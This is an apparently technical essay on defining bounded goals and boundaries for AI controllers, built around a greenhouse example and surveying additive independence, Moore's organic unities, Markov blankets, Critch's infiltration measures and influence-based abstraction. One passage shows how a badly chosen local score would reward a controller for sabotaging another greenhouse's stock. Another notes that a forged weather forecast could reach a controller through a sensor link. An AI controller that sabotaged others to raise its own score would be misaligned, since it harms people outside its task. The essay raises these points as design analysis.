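When value fails to divide, it may still divide once some third set of variables is known. Bacchus and Grove study this property, conditional additive independence, which holds if and only if

u = f(inside, boundary) + g(boundary, outside)

This property is the counterpart of a Markov blanket for value. Once the boundary is known, a Markov blanket splits probabilities into a product, while this property splits values into a sum. A region can have either one without the other. For example, two stocks on separate grids in different countries may have no influence on each other, but the interaction in value is still −8.

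Bacchus and Grove represent conditional additive independence with a graph that joins two variables if the correlation between them matters even when everything else is fixed. A set of variables can serve as the boundary if every path from inside to outside passes through it. They prove that every utility function has a graph that captures exactly its independences of this kind, which is not true of every probability distribution. *CP-nets* (2011), a paper on representing preferences, describes plain additive independence as a very strong property and the conditional version as more promising in practice.

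The designers repair the greenhouse goal by adding one fact to the boundary, which is whether the other stock survives. The function f is then the table above, and g covers the other stock and everything else in the world. The division is exact, but the controller now needs a forecast about a building in another country. Each yes-or-no fact the designers add also doubles the size of the table. Ten other stocks would give 1,024 boundary conditions, unless a summary such as "at least one other stock survives" captures all that matters.

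Dividing value at the boundary can also create bad incentives. Designers can move any amount that depends only on the boundary from f to g without changing the total, so they have a choice of local scores. They might use the full table or award only the gain from saving this stock, which is 1 if the other survives and 9 if it dies. The two scores recommend the same actions as long as the controller cannot affect the other stock. If it can, the second score rewards sabotage, because the other stock's death raises the controller's score from 1 to 9. Under the full table, the same act lowers the score from 10 to 9.

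Sometimes no boundary works. Suppose value is a sum of three terms, f(x, y) + f(y, z) + f(x, z). This might happen if three stocks are valuable partly for the crosses that growers can make between each pair. Fixing any one stock leaves an interaction between the other two. The value still has a simple form, a sum over overlapping groups, which Bacchus and Grove describe as generalised additive independence. A designer can use such a sum to save computation, but not to separate one stock from another.

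### Isolation and organic unities

The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test that seems well suited to bounded goals. To find out whether something is good in itself, we imagine a universe containing only that thing and ask whether that universe would be good. Moore thought that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, so its surroundings cannot change that value.

Moore also argued, in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that a whole may be worth far more or far less than the sum of its parts. He called such wholes organic. His main example is the consciousness of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and consciousness alone may have little value too, but being aware of the object's beauty is very valuable.

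The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) expresses this as a sum, a + b + c, in which a and b are the values of the parts and c belongs to the whole. For the plants, a and b are each 9 and c is −8. If the case in which both parts fail is worth 0, the four-case test measures Moore's c. On a rival reading, the parts themselves change in value, so a stock of plants is worth 9 alone and 1 beside another. Both readings give the same total, but the designers have to decide who subtracts the 8. On Moore's reading, each greenhouse keeps its score of 9 and somebody outside both must subtract 8, whereas on the rival reading the 8 is subtracted within one greenhouse's own score.

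*Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) surveys how some philosophers defend the view that a whole is worth the sum of its parts. Many people think that a life whose days get steadily better is better than one whose days get worse, even if the days have the same total value. One reply is that improvement merely tends to cause other good things. Pleasure at someone's suffering raises a similar problem. If the suffering is worth −10 and the pleasure 3, the sum of −7 implies that the pleasure improves matters, which few people accept. A defender of sums can answer that "being pleased" is too incomplete to have a value, and that only "being pleased at this" has one. For a bounded goal, that answer means enlarging the region until it contains whatever the pleasure is about.

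Schwarz goes further in *Is value additive?* and treats additivity as a rule for listing what matters. He likes cycling and likes music, but not both at once. The values add up once the list includes a third thing he cares about, which is being able to focus. On this view, whenever a sum fails, the list is incomplete. The rule works for the plants. If the species' survival is worth 9 points and having two stocks is worth 1 more, the totals are 10, 9, 9 and 0. But whether the species survives depends on both greenhouses, so value can add up over the features people care about without dividing between the greenhouses.

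### Cutting across time

Goals with a deadline divide the world by time, but the economist and philosopher John Broome argues that value does not divide that way. In *The value of living longer*, he compares two populations in which exactly two people are alive at every moment, all equally well off. In one, people live twice as long, say 80 years instead of 40. Over 160 years, that population contains four lives and the other contains eight, but both contain 320 years of living. The two populations look the same at every moment, so valuing each moment separately and then combining the results makes them equally good, yet most people think the longer lives are better.

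One reply is that the length of a life has no value beyond the well-being it contains. This implies that replacing a person with a new one who is equally happy loses nothing. Another reply counts life expectancy as part of a person's health at each moment, so that it appears in the snapshots. Broome calls this dispersion and says it needs a justification. Anyone who already knows the value of the whole can divide it among the parts in countless ways, but dividing it doesn't help to find it. The same applies to the repaired greenhouse goal, whose designers could fill in its boundary table only because they already knew what both stocks were worth together.

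Broome finds it much more plausible that value divides between people's lives. If overall value depends only on how well each person's life goes, one can value each life as a whole and then combine the results. Equality can fit this view too, since Broome argues that inequality is bad because it is unfair to particular individuals. So for some values, a boundary around one person's whole life works better than a boundary around one year of everybody's life.

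Promises also connect different times. If a grower promised last year to send forty seedlings to a botanic garden, sending them today is worth more than it would otherwise be, although the seedlings and the garden are the same. The boundary of a goal that covers only today must therefore include what the grower has promised.

### What might have happened

Value can also depend on events that never happen. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015) describes a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who have equal need and equal rights to it. Many people would rather the hospital held a fair lottery than gave the kidney directly to either patient, because the loser would at least have had a chance. But if utility depends only on who gets the kidney, the lottery is worth the average of the two outcomes, which cannot be higher than both.

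Regret has a similar effect in the Allais paradox. People tend to choose £2,400 for certain over a lottery in which 33 tickets in 100 pay £2,500, 66 pay £2,400 and one pays nothing. But if the 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, people tend to prefer 33 tickets that pay £2,500 to 34 that pay £2,400. In each choice, the 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so they wouldn't affect the preference if value were separable. But people feel more regret at winning nothing when they have turned down a certain £2,400.

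The economist Paul Samuelson defended separability by arguing that a coin cannot land both heads and tails, so what would happen on heads should not affect the value of what happens on tails, or vice versa. Broome thinks this creates at least a presumption in favour of separability. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that Samuelson's argument supports a different principle, that only what actually happens matters, and that this principle alone does not imply separability. They reject both principles as requirements of rationality, and extend Jeffrey's theory of events so that "Bob would have got the kidney if the coin had landed heads" can have its own desirability.

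If a bounded goal's region starts before the draw, designers can score "Bob dies after a fair lottery" above "Bob dies without one". If the region starts at the operation, the patients and the kidney are the same in both cases, so the score can depend on the fairness of the allocation only through conditions at the boundary.

### Sums over growing regions

Some ethicists use finite regions because the total value of the whole world may be undefined. Wilkinson notes in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* that, according to current physics, the universe probably contains infinitely many happy and unhappy experiences. Adding an infinite positive amount to an infinite negative one gives no defined total. A theory that ranks outcomes by their totals then cannot rank any available outcome above another.

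Expansionism, which Wilkinson adapts from Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, compares running totals instead. Choose a starting point p in space and time, and add up the difference in value between worlds A and B at every point within a distance r. World A is better if, for every choice of p, there is some radius beyond which this sum always stays positive:

Σ (V_A(x) − V_B(x)) > 0, over all points x within r of p

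In an example from Vallentyne and Kagan, one world has a happy life at every point of a grid from time 1 onwards, while another has a row of happy lives at time 0 and none afterwards. Both worlds contain infinitely many happy lives. With one dimension of space, the region within a radius of 2 of a point in the row contains 4 lives in the first world and 5 in the second. At a radius of 3 the counts are 11 and 7, and at 10 they are 148 and 21. The first world is better, but a comparison that stopped at a radius of 2 would favor the second.

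If an action changes only finitely many places, the sum stops changing once the circle contains them all. If the action's only effect is to save a crop worth 10, the difference is 10 for every circle that includes the crop. Expansionism therefore supports a bounded goal when the action's effects are bounded and each place has its own value. It does not determine where to count the −8 that belongs to two greenhouses jointly.

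One objection to expansionism is that its ranking depends on where the lives are. Spreading the same infinite population more thinly can make a world worse, although nobody in it is worse off. But expansionism treats two worlds as equal if they differ only by a swap of the values at two points, and Wilkinson thinks this makes it impartial between places.

Wilkinson's main concern is relativity. The radius r combines distances in space with intervals of time, and observers moving at different speeds measure these differently. They therefore draw different regions around the same point and can disagree about which world is better. Wilkinson considers this absurd, and argues that a modified theory using tools from physics gives every observer the same answer.

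### Stitching local judgements together

People judge the decoration of a room or the future of a valley from a description short enough to hold in mind. A ranking of whole histories would have to combine many such judgements, made at different scales and often by different people.

In the greenhouse example, the two curators' scores add up to 18 if each values their own stock as though it were the last, and to 2 if each assumes the other stock is safe. The correct total is 10. Suppose protecting a stock uses resources worth 3. In the first case both curators protect their stocks, and the result is worth 10 − 6 = 4. In the second neither does, and if both stocks die the result is worth 0. The best plan is for exactly one curator to protect their stock, which yields 9 − 3 = 6, but the curators would not arrive at this plan by each following their own score.

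Even where value divides, the parts need a common unit. Suppose one overseer judges that a healthy crop is worth 300 litres of water, another that 300 litres are worth one school meal, and a third that a school meal is worth two healthy crops. Each judgement is reasonable alone, but together they imply that one crop is worth two. A single scale exists only if the exchange rates around every loop multiply to 1. Ten kinds of goods have 45 pairwise exchange rates. On a single scale, any nine rates that connect all ten goods determine the other 36. Overseers who set the rates independently will almost certainly contradict one another somewhere, so someone has to decide whose judgement to change.

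Bacchus and Grove point out that even if each variable is utility independent of all the rest, one function per variable is not enough, because the total may also need a constant for every group of variables that interact. Twenty local goals form 1,048,555 groups of two or more, including 190 pairs, so designers have to assume that nearly all of these constants are zero. They could easily miss an interaction between two greenhouses in different countries.

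## Drawing the boundary with Markov blankets

In the rare-plant example, the designers added the fate of the other stock to the boundary because value depended on it. A boundary also has to include whatever influences the region. The standard tool for finding those variables is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside statistically independent. If a blanket surrounds the greenhouse, a controller that knows the blanket's state can predict the crop without knowing anything else about the valley.

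### Blankets on a small graph

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, explain Markov blankets with a burglar alarm example adapted from Judea Pearl, who introduced the concept in 1988. A burglar or a neighbour's cat may cause movement in a house. The movement or a power surge may set off the alarm. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner if they hear it, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent.

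If the two phone calls are the inside, their blanket consists of the alarm and John's tinnitus. For someone who knows neither of these, a call from Gloria or news of a burglar makes a call from John more likely. Someone who knows both blanket variables can't predict either call any better by also learning about the burglar, the cat, the movement or the surge.

The movement has a larger blanket. It contains the movement's direct causes (the burglar and the cat), its direct effect (the alarm), and the power surge, which doesn't influence movement but can also cause the alarm. To see why the surge belongs there, we can ignore the burglar and the cat and assume that movement and a surge each have an independent probability of 0.1, and that either one always triggers the alarm. Hearing the alarm then raises the probability of movement to 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53%. Learning that a surge occurred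 brings it back down to 10%, because the surge explains the alarm, while learning that there was no surge makes movement certain.

A blanket therefore includes the inside's direct causes and effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. For example, if the greenhouse designers put the reservoir's level on the boundary because the valve affects it, they should add the village's taps, which also affect the level.

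Wentworth calls this kind of blanket structural, because it is a set of nodes that cuts the graph in two. He prefers a more general definition, in which a blanket is any random variable that, once known, makes two groups of variables independent of each other. Suppose light enters the greenhouse through 100 panes, and the air's warming depends only on the total amount. If the graph has a node for each pane, a structural blanket must include all 100 nodes. Under the general definition, the total alone is a blanket, even though no node represents it.

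### Critch's definition

The alarm network has no clock, but a region persists through time and keeps exchanging things with its surroundings. Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, adapts blankets to this case in order to define the boundary of a living system. Critch assumes a world that moves from one state to the next, with the future depending on the past only through the present. He then divides each state into four parts. Fitted to the greenhouse, they might be:

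| Part | In the greenhouse | Its next state may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Interior, V (Critch's "viscera") | crop, soil, air, the controller's memory | V, A, P |
| Active boundary, A | valve and vent motors | V, A, P |
| Passive boundary, P | outdoor sensors, water arriving in the pipe, light on the glass | A, P, E |
| Environment, E | reservoir, village, weather, everything else | A, P, E |

Sixteen arrows could run from the four parts at one moment to the four parts at the next, and four of them must be absent. The environment must not act directly on the interior (for example, hail falling through a broken roof) or on the active boundary (a passer-by turning the valve by hand). The interior must not act directly on the environment (mould spores escaping through a crack) or on the passive boundary (a tall crop shading the outdoor light sensor).

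No real boundary is this tight, so Critch measures the leaks:

Infiltration = Agg_t I( (V_t+1, A_t+1) ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t )

Exfiltration = Agg_t I( (P_t+1, E_t+1) ; V_t | A_t, P_t, E_t )

Here I(X ; Y | Z) is the conditional mutual information, the average number of bits you learn about X from Y if you already know Z. Agg is any way of combining the values for different times, such as taking their average or maximum. Infiltration thus measures how much knowing the environment would improve a prediction of the next interior and active boundary that already uses the present interior and boundary. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the outward direction.

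Infiltration and exfiltration can both be zero while the two sides affect each other greatly. When the controller drains the reservoir, the village runs dry, but exfiltration is zero because the influence passes through the valve, which is part of the active boundary. Similarly, a drought that kills the crop by emptying the pipe causes no infiltration. The measures show only whether influences keep to their recognised channels, which a designer needs to know before replacing the outside with a boundary condition.

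*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a 2023 summary of Critch's idea, treats infiltration across a person's blanket as a violation of that person's boundary. A commenter replied that knowing an attacker can get in only through the recognised channels helps little. For instance, a forged weather forecast can reach the greenhouse controller through an ordinary sensor link and ruin the crop without any infiltration. The commenter added that an agent could even harm itself by modelling something hostile outside too faithfully, without any suspicious message crossing the boundary.

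Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, liked the definition but rejected the division of the boundary into active and passive parts. A feature may be controlled by both sides, like a vent flap that a motor and the wind can both move, or by neither. Critch suggested assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant thought this a little too approximate. He would define the active part as the smallest part of the boundary that carries all the information flowing out of the interior, and the passive part as the smallest that carries all the information flowing in from the environment. Under these definitions, the flap could belong to both parts.

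A further difficulty, more important for bounded goals, is that Critch's four variables together describe everything in the world at each moment, so an agent smaller than its world can't compute either measure from the definition. It would have to estimate both from compressed variables, which Critch left for later work.

### Decisions that preserve the boundary

Glass lasts for years without any effort from the plants behind it, but a cell has to keep maintaining its membrane. Critch therefore adds a requirement about behaviour. He defines a decision rule as a function that takes the present interior and boundary and returns probabilities for what the interior and active boundary will be next:

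r : (V_t, A_t, P_t) → probabilities of (V_t+1, A_t+1)

A rule's inputs leave out the environment, so it can describe a system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. In general the rule will be somewhat wrong, and one measure of its error is how much the system's behaviour would surprise somebody who used the rule to predict it. The rule fits a stretch of time if its combined error over that stretch is small.

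A rule continues to describe a system only if the system's actions under that rule don't lead to a future in which the rule no longer fits. The definition is deliberately circular. A living system makes decisions that preserve its boundary, the division into active and passive parts, and its own tendency to make such decisions. Mathematicians call a solution to such a condition a fixed point, because applying the process to it returns the same thing.

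Suppose the greenhouse controller's rule is to wedge the door open on hot afternoons. The rule predicts the first afternoon well. But the wind then blows through the open door straight onto the plants, and no rule that ignores the environment can predict what happens to them. A rule that cools the plants by misting them leaves the door shut and keeps predicting well. A rule that predicts well doesn't imply good decisions, since a controller that reliably overwaters its plants may follow its rule exactly.

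A bounded goal can do without this requirement, because a region does not have to be alive. But a similar requirement applies in practice, because the controller chooses its actions with a local model that is accurate only while the boundary holds. An action that breaks the boundary makes the predictions used to choose it unreliable.

### How much a small leak can matter

Suppose the next bit inside copies a bit in the environment one time in ten and otherwise depends on the toss of a fair coin. If the outside bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the two agree with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Somebody who doesn't know the outside bit has 1 bit of uncertainty about the inside one. Somebody who does know it has

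−0.55 × log₂ 0.55 − 0.45 × log₂ 0.45 ≈ 0.9928 bits

so the infiltration is about 0.0072 bits per step.

Even with so little mutual information, changing the outside bit from 0 to 1 raises the probability of a 1 inside from 0.45 to 0.55. If a 1 means that a crop worth 10 survives, this raises the expected value by 1. If the crop is the last of its species and worth 10,000, the same change in probability raises the expected value by 1,000. Mutual information depends only on probabilities, so multiplying every utility by a thousand doesn't change it.

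Rare disasters widen the gap. Suppose a storm breaks the greenhouse roof on one day in a thousand, and the crop dies on those days and no others. The infiltration is then only about 0.011 bits a day. Traffic noise that makes the glass vibrate might carry thousands of bits a second into the greenhouse without harming the crop, so a designer who set a limit in bits would fix the vibration first.

The figure also depends on what the interior records. Suppose the interior in the copying example keeps a log of which steps were copies. On those steps the outside bit completely determines the inside bit, so the average leak is 0.1 bits, about fourteen times the figure without the log, although the influence on the inside bit is the same. The choice of Agg also matters. If a full bit gets through at one known step in a thousand and nothing gets through at the others, the average is 0.001 bits and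 the maximum is 1 bit. The maximum makes more sense for a goal that a single intrusion can ruin, but it still doesn't measure how much damage the intrusion does.

### Leaks depend on the assumed histories

Critch's measures are averages over a probability distribution on complete histories of the world, and someone has to supply that distribution. Suppose a hole in the greenhouse roof lets rain through to dry soil. The infiltration through the same hole is zero if the assumed histories contain no rain, 0.08 bits a day if it rains on 1% of days, and 1 bit a day if it rains on half of them.

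A reliable sensor can hide the hole. If a rain gauge on the passive boundary always shows whether it is raining, someone who has read the gauge can't predict any better by also observing the rain, so the hole counts for zero bits in any climate. That is correct for prediction, but it would mislead a designer who wanted to know whether the soil would stay dry if the gauge failed.

One commenter on Critch's idea considered how to apply the measures to Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life in which stable patterns glide around. If the assumed histories contain only a single glider in an otherwise empty world, many arbitrary ways of dividing that world would show little leakage. The glider stands out only in histories where other things happen to it, such as bullets that it survives or dodges, and somebody then has to decide which bullets are realistic. The commenter proposed starting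 with the world's stable mechanisms, such as a gun that fires in random directions, and intervening on them to test for a boundary. For a greenhouse, this means spraying the roof with a hose and checking the soil. The test would reveal the hole in the roof even in a desert, but the designers still have to think of testing with water.

### An agent that moves

Sam Eisenstat, an AI researcher, found a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on the histories. The argument, which Demski published in November 2023, concerns physics-style graphs in which each node stands for one place at one time.

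A greenhouse that stays put occupies a fixed set of these nodes, and so does a greenhouse on a train that runs to a fixed timetable. But a planter on wheels that rolls one metre left or right every minute, towards whichever side is brighter, could be in any of 11 places after ten minutes. A set of nodes that covers all 11 includes ten places where the planter isn't, and a smaller set misses the planter in some histories. So no fixed set contains exactly the planter in every history. The same is true of anything whose path depends on what it meets, which includes almost everything people would call an agent.

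Waiting to see which way the planter goes doesn't help, because whether a set of variables is a blanket depends on the probabilities in the model before anyone learns the outcomes. If every value were already known, no variable could provide information about another, so any set would trivially count as a blanket. Another option is a graph with one node for the planter at each minute, wherever it may be. Demski pointed out that such a graph already contains the planter as an object, so nobody needs a blanket to find it.

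Wentworth replied that the argument defeats only structural blankets. General blankets can use variables such as "the light falling on the planter's leaves", which is a legitimate random variable even though it depends on the planter's position and on the light in every place the planter might be. Demski then withdrew the argument, saying he had wrongly assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model.

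Wentworth and Demski still disagreed about how much of the problem was left. Wentworth thought Eisenstat was basically right that anyone who knows which function of the world is the blanket presumably already knows where the agent is, and that the simple account therefore lacks a piece. Demski answered that a person could know that skin temperature, lighting and the like form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

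Both seem to be right, but about different tasks. Critch's definition already allows for moving objects, because the interior and the boundary are functions of the whole state of the world. The planter's position can count as part of the environment. The wheels, which belong to the active boundary, change that position, which affects what the light sensor reads next. This requires none of the four forbidden arrows, and nobody has to know the position in advance. But somebody still has to write the function that picks the planter out of a raw physical state, which is the same task as recognising a tomato plant among quarks.

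Demski's remaining worry was that Critch needs a boundary with inputs and outputs, which are causal ideas, whereas a general blanket guarantees only statistical independence. For example, one could reduce the light on the planter's leaves by putting up a shade, waiting for a cloud or pushing the planter into a corner. These lead to different futures, so the effect of "reducing the light on the leaves" is not well defined. Another commenter suggested using causal abstraction, which maps a detailed causal model onto a simpler one and requires interventions in the two to match. The light on the leaves would then qualify as an input only if the different ways of changing it had the same consequences in the simpler model. Nobody in the exchange showed that a moving agent's boundary would pass this test.

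Eisenstat's objection doesn't affect goals defined over fixed coordinates, only goals about things that can move.

### Whether blankets are in the world or only in models

Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about what a Markov blanket is. Much of the argument concerns the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. According to this theory, living things persist by minimising free energy, which is roughly a measure of how badly their internal model accounts for what they sense. Friston and several others treat the blanket as the actual boundary of an organism and hold that the organism ceases to exist if the blanket breaks down.

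Bruineberg and colleagues trace this use to a simulation that Friston published in 2013. Particles moved through a thick fluid and affected one another over short distances, but a third of them could not exert electrochemical force on the rest. When the run ended, Friston drew a graph of the electrochemical effects between particles. He labelled the eight most densely connected particles as internal and identified their blanket. On a plot of the fluid, the blanket particles formed a shell around the eight, like a cell membrane.

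Bruineberg and colleagues find the shell unsurprising, because forces that act only over short distances will connect a clump of particles mainly to its neighbours. They also object that the result depended on the modeller's choices. The graph left out the Newtonian forces in the simulation, and a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have produced a different graph. They call the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket", and liken the two to contour lines on a map and rivers in a landscape. Arguing for a Friston blanket requires extra philosophical premises, and the argument then depends mostly on those premises.

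In a preprint of the same paper, Bruineberg and colleagues show that somebody has to choose what counts as inside before a blanket can be found, so the blanket can't determine that choice. They take a network of 20 variables and label one of them internal, which gives a blanket of six variables. Labelling a neighbouring variable internal instead gives a different blanket.

This objection matters less for a bounded goal than for a theory of life. The designers have already chosen the greenhouse, and they need the blanket only to identify which outside facts to forecast. An accurate model is enough for that. The objection is stronger if a machine must find boundaries that nobody has chosen for it, for example to protect people's boundaries.

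The journal published the paper with 35 commentaries. One of them, *Markov blankets as boundary conditions* (2022), argues that Bruineberg and colleagues underrate blankets as real boundaries of systems. It says that how real they are depends on how physics separates any system from its environment, and that explaining this separation requires a realist view of science. The greenhouse fits this argument well. An engineer calculating heat loss may choose to stop the calculation at the glass, but the temperature of the glass is a fact about the world, and using the wrong temperature will make the result wrong.

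Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that it is useful to distinguish blankets as tools from blankets as things, but they see a continuum between the two instead of a sharp line. Another commentary argues that a general theory of agents shouldn't be expected to yield a single boundary, and that needing extra assumptions doesn't make those assumptions arbitrary. A third suggests that the parts of a blanket might be parts of an organism's functional organisation instead of particular bits of matter. It concedes that a realist must then explain how to identify that organisation while the matter keeps changing. Wentworth's reply to Eisenstat has the same problem, because a variable that follows an object is useful only to someone who can already identify the object.

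### Systems with feedback

Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, doubt that systems usually have blankets when they continually exchange influences with their surroundings and a flow of energy keeps them out of equilibrium. Organisms and heated greenhouses are both systems of this kind. This difficulty does not depend on whether blankets are real.

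Feedback and memory can prevent a boundary from being a Markov blanket. Suppose the boundary shows a new random bit every minute, and the inside and outside each copy the bit it showed a minute ago. The two sides never interact directly, but their bits are always equal, and the boundary's present bit reveals nothing about them. Someone who knows only the boundary's present bit could still learn a full bit about the inside by looking at the outside, so the boundary is not a blanket at that moment.

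Critch's measures avoid this problem because they compare one moment with the next and take the present interior as known. In the example, the next inside bit is the boundary's present bit, so the outside bit adds no information and infiltration is zero. Infiltration stays zero with any amount of feedback, as long as each influence takes its permitted route and the random disturbances on the two sides are independent. However, predicting the inside now requires knowing either its present state or the boundary's past. A controller with good indoor sensors may know enough, but a person outside who reads only the present boundary does not.

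Researchers still dispute how often ordinary blankets fail. In one simulated nonequilibrium Ising model, a network of two-state units that influence one another, systems further from equilibrium tended to be further from having a blanket. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), which comments on related work by Aguilera, Buckley and two others, identifies constraints on which systems should have blankets but leaves open whether realistic models satisfy them. A more optimistic result, which uses a "blanket index" to score how well a system fits the blanket assumption, is that the probability of finding a blanket between subsets of a system approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

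That result concerns systems in a steady state, whose long-run statistics no longer change. A greenhouse may be far from a steady state on the one day that matters, particularly if the crop is growing or a storm is coming. A high probability that large systems in general have blankets also does not guarantee that one lies where the designers want the boundary.

### Finding boundaries in data

Designers who don't know which variables separate a region from its surroundings can try to learn them from recorded data. Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (December 2025) does this with unlabelled data, in which each variable is just a series of numbers. Zarncke grants that all real boundaries leak, and that agents need them to leak to learn and cooperate. He therefore looks for boundaries that leak at most a small amount of mutual information, ε.

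His program first discards variables that hardly change. It then groups the rest into N clusters according to how much information they share, and tests whether each cluster is separate from everything else to within ε. An exact version of the test requires the cluster's next internal state and the next state of the outside to be independent, given the cluster's present internal state, inputs and outputs. If the clusters fail, the program reduces N and tries again. Once they pass, it sorts each cluster's variables into inputs, outputs and internal variables, and treats the rest as external.

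Zarncke ran the program on data from simple simulated controllers in a shared environment. When controllers shared resources or otherwise interacted, the program quickly merged them into one agent. Two greenhouses that drew on the same reservoir would probably merge too. Such merging is a failure if the purpose is to count agents, but designers of a bounded goal could take it as a warning that the greenhouses are less separate than they had assumed.

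Other errors have no such use. The program grouped solar panels that respond identically to the sun into a single agent, however far apart they were. It also tended to misclassify variables that rarely change. An emergency shutter that closes on average once in a thousand days has only a 3% chance of closing during a 30-day recording, so the program would probably discard it as inactive, although it might be the most important part of the boundary. An unrecorded common cause can also put the boundaries in the wrong places, and an agent may change its behaviour after the recording ends.

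The search also takes a lot of computation. With 20 variables, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to label them as input, output, internal or external. Clustering avoids trying them all, but Zarncke says that the algorithm still scales combinatorially with the number of variables and does not yet find agents in real-world data. He hopes for better methods because people manage the task fairly well, though he notes that they often do it by prodding a thing to see whether it evades them. His program only analyzes observations, so it can't determine the direction of an influence by disturbing one side and measuring the effect on the other.

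Zarncke also mentions work on Markov blanket density, an idea from June 2025. It assigns each point in space a number from 0 (full coupling) to 1 (full separation) instead of drawing a sharp boundary. Designers could use a map of these numbers to see that the greenhouse's north wall is tight and its door is not, and they wouldn't have to decide whether the greenhouse as a whole has a blanket. But the density measures statistical independence, so a draught that chills the seedlings counts no more than an equally informative one that stirs the leaves.

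## Replacing the outside and bounding the error

Once designers have drawn a boundary, they need a substitute for what lies beyond it. They can forecast the influences that will cross the boundary and build the forecast into a model of the inside, or they can move the boundary out until what lies beyond it hardly affects the goal. Researchers who study groups of interacting agents have developed both approaches and worked out how much a controller can lose by using them.

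### Building a causal cut-out

*A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) introduces influence-based abstraction with the example of a waiter, who needs to know how long a dish will take but not how the cook prepares it. The method turns a causal graph of the whole problem into a causal cut-out, a part of the graph in which a forecast replaces the arrows from outside.

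Designers first choose the local variables. These need not be close together in space, but they must include everything that directly affects the agent's observations or reward. For the greenhouse, they might be the soil moisture, the crop's condition and the flow of water in the pipe.

The next step is to find the influence sources, which are the variables outside this set that have an arrow into it. The pipe's flow depends directly on the reservoir's level, so the level is an influence source. The village's taps are not, because they affect the greenhouse only by lowering that level.

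The designers then look for a set D of past local variables and actions such that, once D is known, the rest of the local history doesn't help predict the influence sources. Standard algorithms can find a smallest such set from the graph. For the greenhouse, D might contain the past flow readings and the amounts of water the controller has drawn.

Finally, they insert the forecast into the rule for how the local variables change:

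P(x′ | x, D, a) = Σ P(x′ | x, a, u) × I(u | D)

Here x is the present local state, a is the agent's action, and x′ is the next value of a local variable that the outside affects. The sum runs over the possible values u of the influence sources, and I(u | D) is the probability of each value given the local history. This forecast is the boundary condition. Summing over u removes it from the rule, which then refers only to things inside the region. Local variables that no outside variable acts on keep their ordinary rules.

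### The rover and the satellite

In an example from Oliehoek and colleagues, a rover on Mars must drive to a goal. A satellite can plan a route for it, but planning uses battery power that the satellite could save for other rovers. The rover's local variables include its position and whether it has a plan. The satellite's action is the only influence source, since its battery and the other rovers affect this rover only through that action.

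Suppose the battery is equally likely to be charged or flat and stays that way. A charged satellite sends a plan at each step with probability 0.6, and a flat one never does. At the start, the probability that a plan arrives at the next step is 0.3. After one step without a plan, the probability that the battery is charged drops from 0.5 to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, so the probability of a plan at the next step drops to 0.17. After two steps without a plan, it is 0.08. A rover that used a fixed probability of 0.3 would wait too long for help.

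A boundary condition usually has to depend on history. In the complete model, the present state is enough to predict the next one. When designers remove the battery from the model, the rover's past has to supply some of the information that the battery's state provided. The rover can't see the battery, but how long it has waited is evidence about the battery's state. The history can be short, however. In this example, a plan never disappears once it has arrived, so the rover only needs to remember whether and when it arrived.

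The greenhouse forecast must also account for the controller's own actions. Suppose the designers monitor the pipe on days when the controller draws 300 litres and find that the pipe never runs dry. If their forecast leaves out the amount drawn, the controller will treat drawing 900 litres as equally safe.

Several local variables may also share an influence source. Suppose a storm with probability 0.1 cuts off both water and electricity. Separate forecasts correctly give each failure a probability of 0.1, but multiplying them gives 0.01 for losing both, when the true probability is 0.1. Oliehoek and colleagues show that separate forecasts are enough if each variable has its own sources and those sources are independent given D.

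### What the exact version preserves

If the forecast is exact, an agent that plans with the cut-out can expect the same total reward as one that plans with the complete model. To compare plans, an agent needs only the probabilities of its future observations and rewards. The designers chose the local variables so that observations and rewards depend directly on them alone, and the formula gives the right probabilities for how those variables change. Oliehoek and colleagues prove this result for a broad class of problems, including those in which the agent sees only part of its own region. Other agents may follow any fixed policy, including a learning rule.

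The result concerns only the agent's own reward. Oliehoek and colleagues leave out the agent's influence on others because it is irrelevant to finding the agent's best policy. Draining the reservoir matters to the controller only if it weakens the flow while the goal still applies. If value cannot be split into separate parts inside and outside the boundary, the designers must add the outside facts it depends on to the local variables before the method applies.

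### The cost of an imperfect forecast

An exact forecast needs a probability distribution for every possible local history. With one yes-or-no reading a minute, a single day has 2¹⁴⁴⁰ possible histories, a number with 434 digits. Each history may also require the kind of difficult calculation in the complete model that the designers wanted to avoid.

Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, therefore learn the forecast from data. They run the complete simulation a limited number of times while the agent acts at random, and record the local histories and the influence sources. They train a neural network to predict the sources from the histories, put its predictions into the formula, and find the best policy for the resulting local model. This saves time if finding the policy takes many more runs than training the network, because the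 local model runs much faster.

They prove that the agent's loss is limited as follows:

V* − V ≤ 2h²|R| × ε

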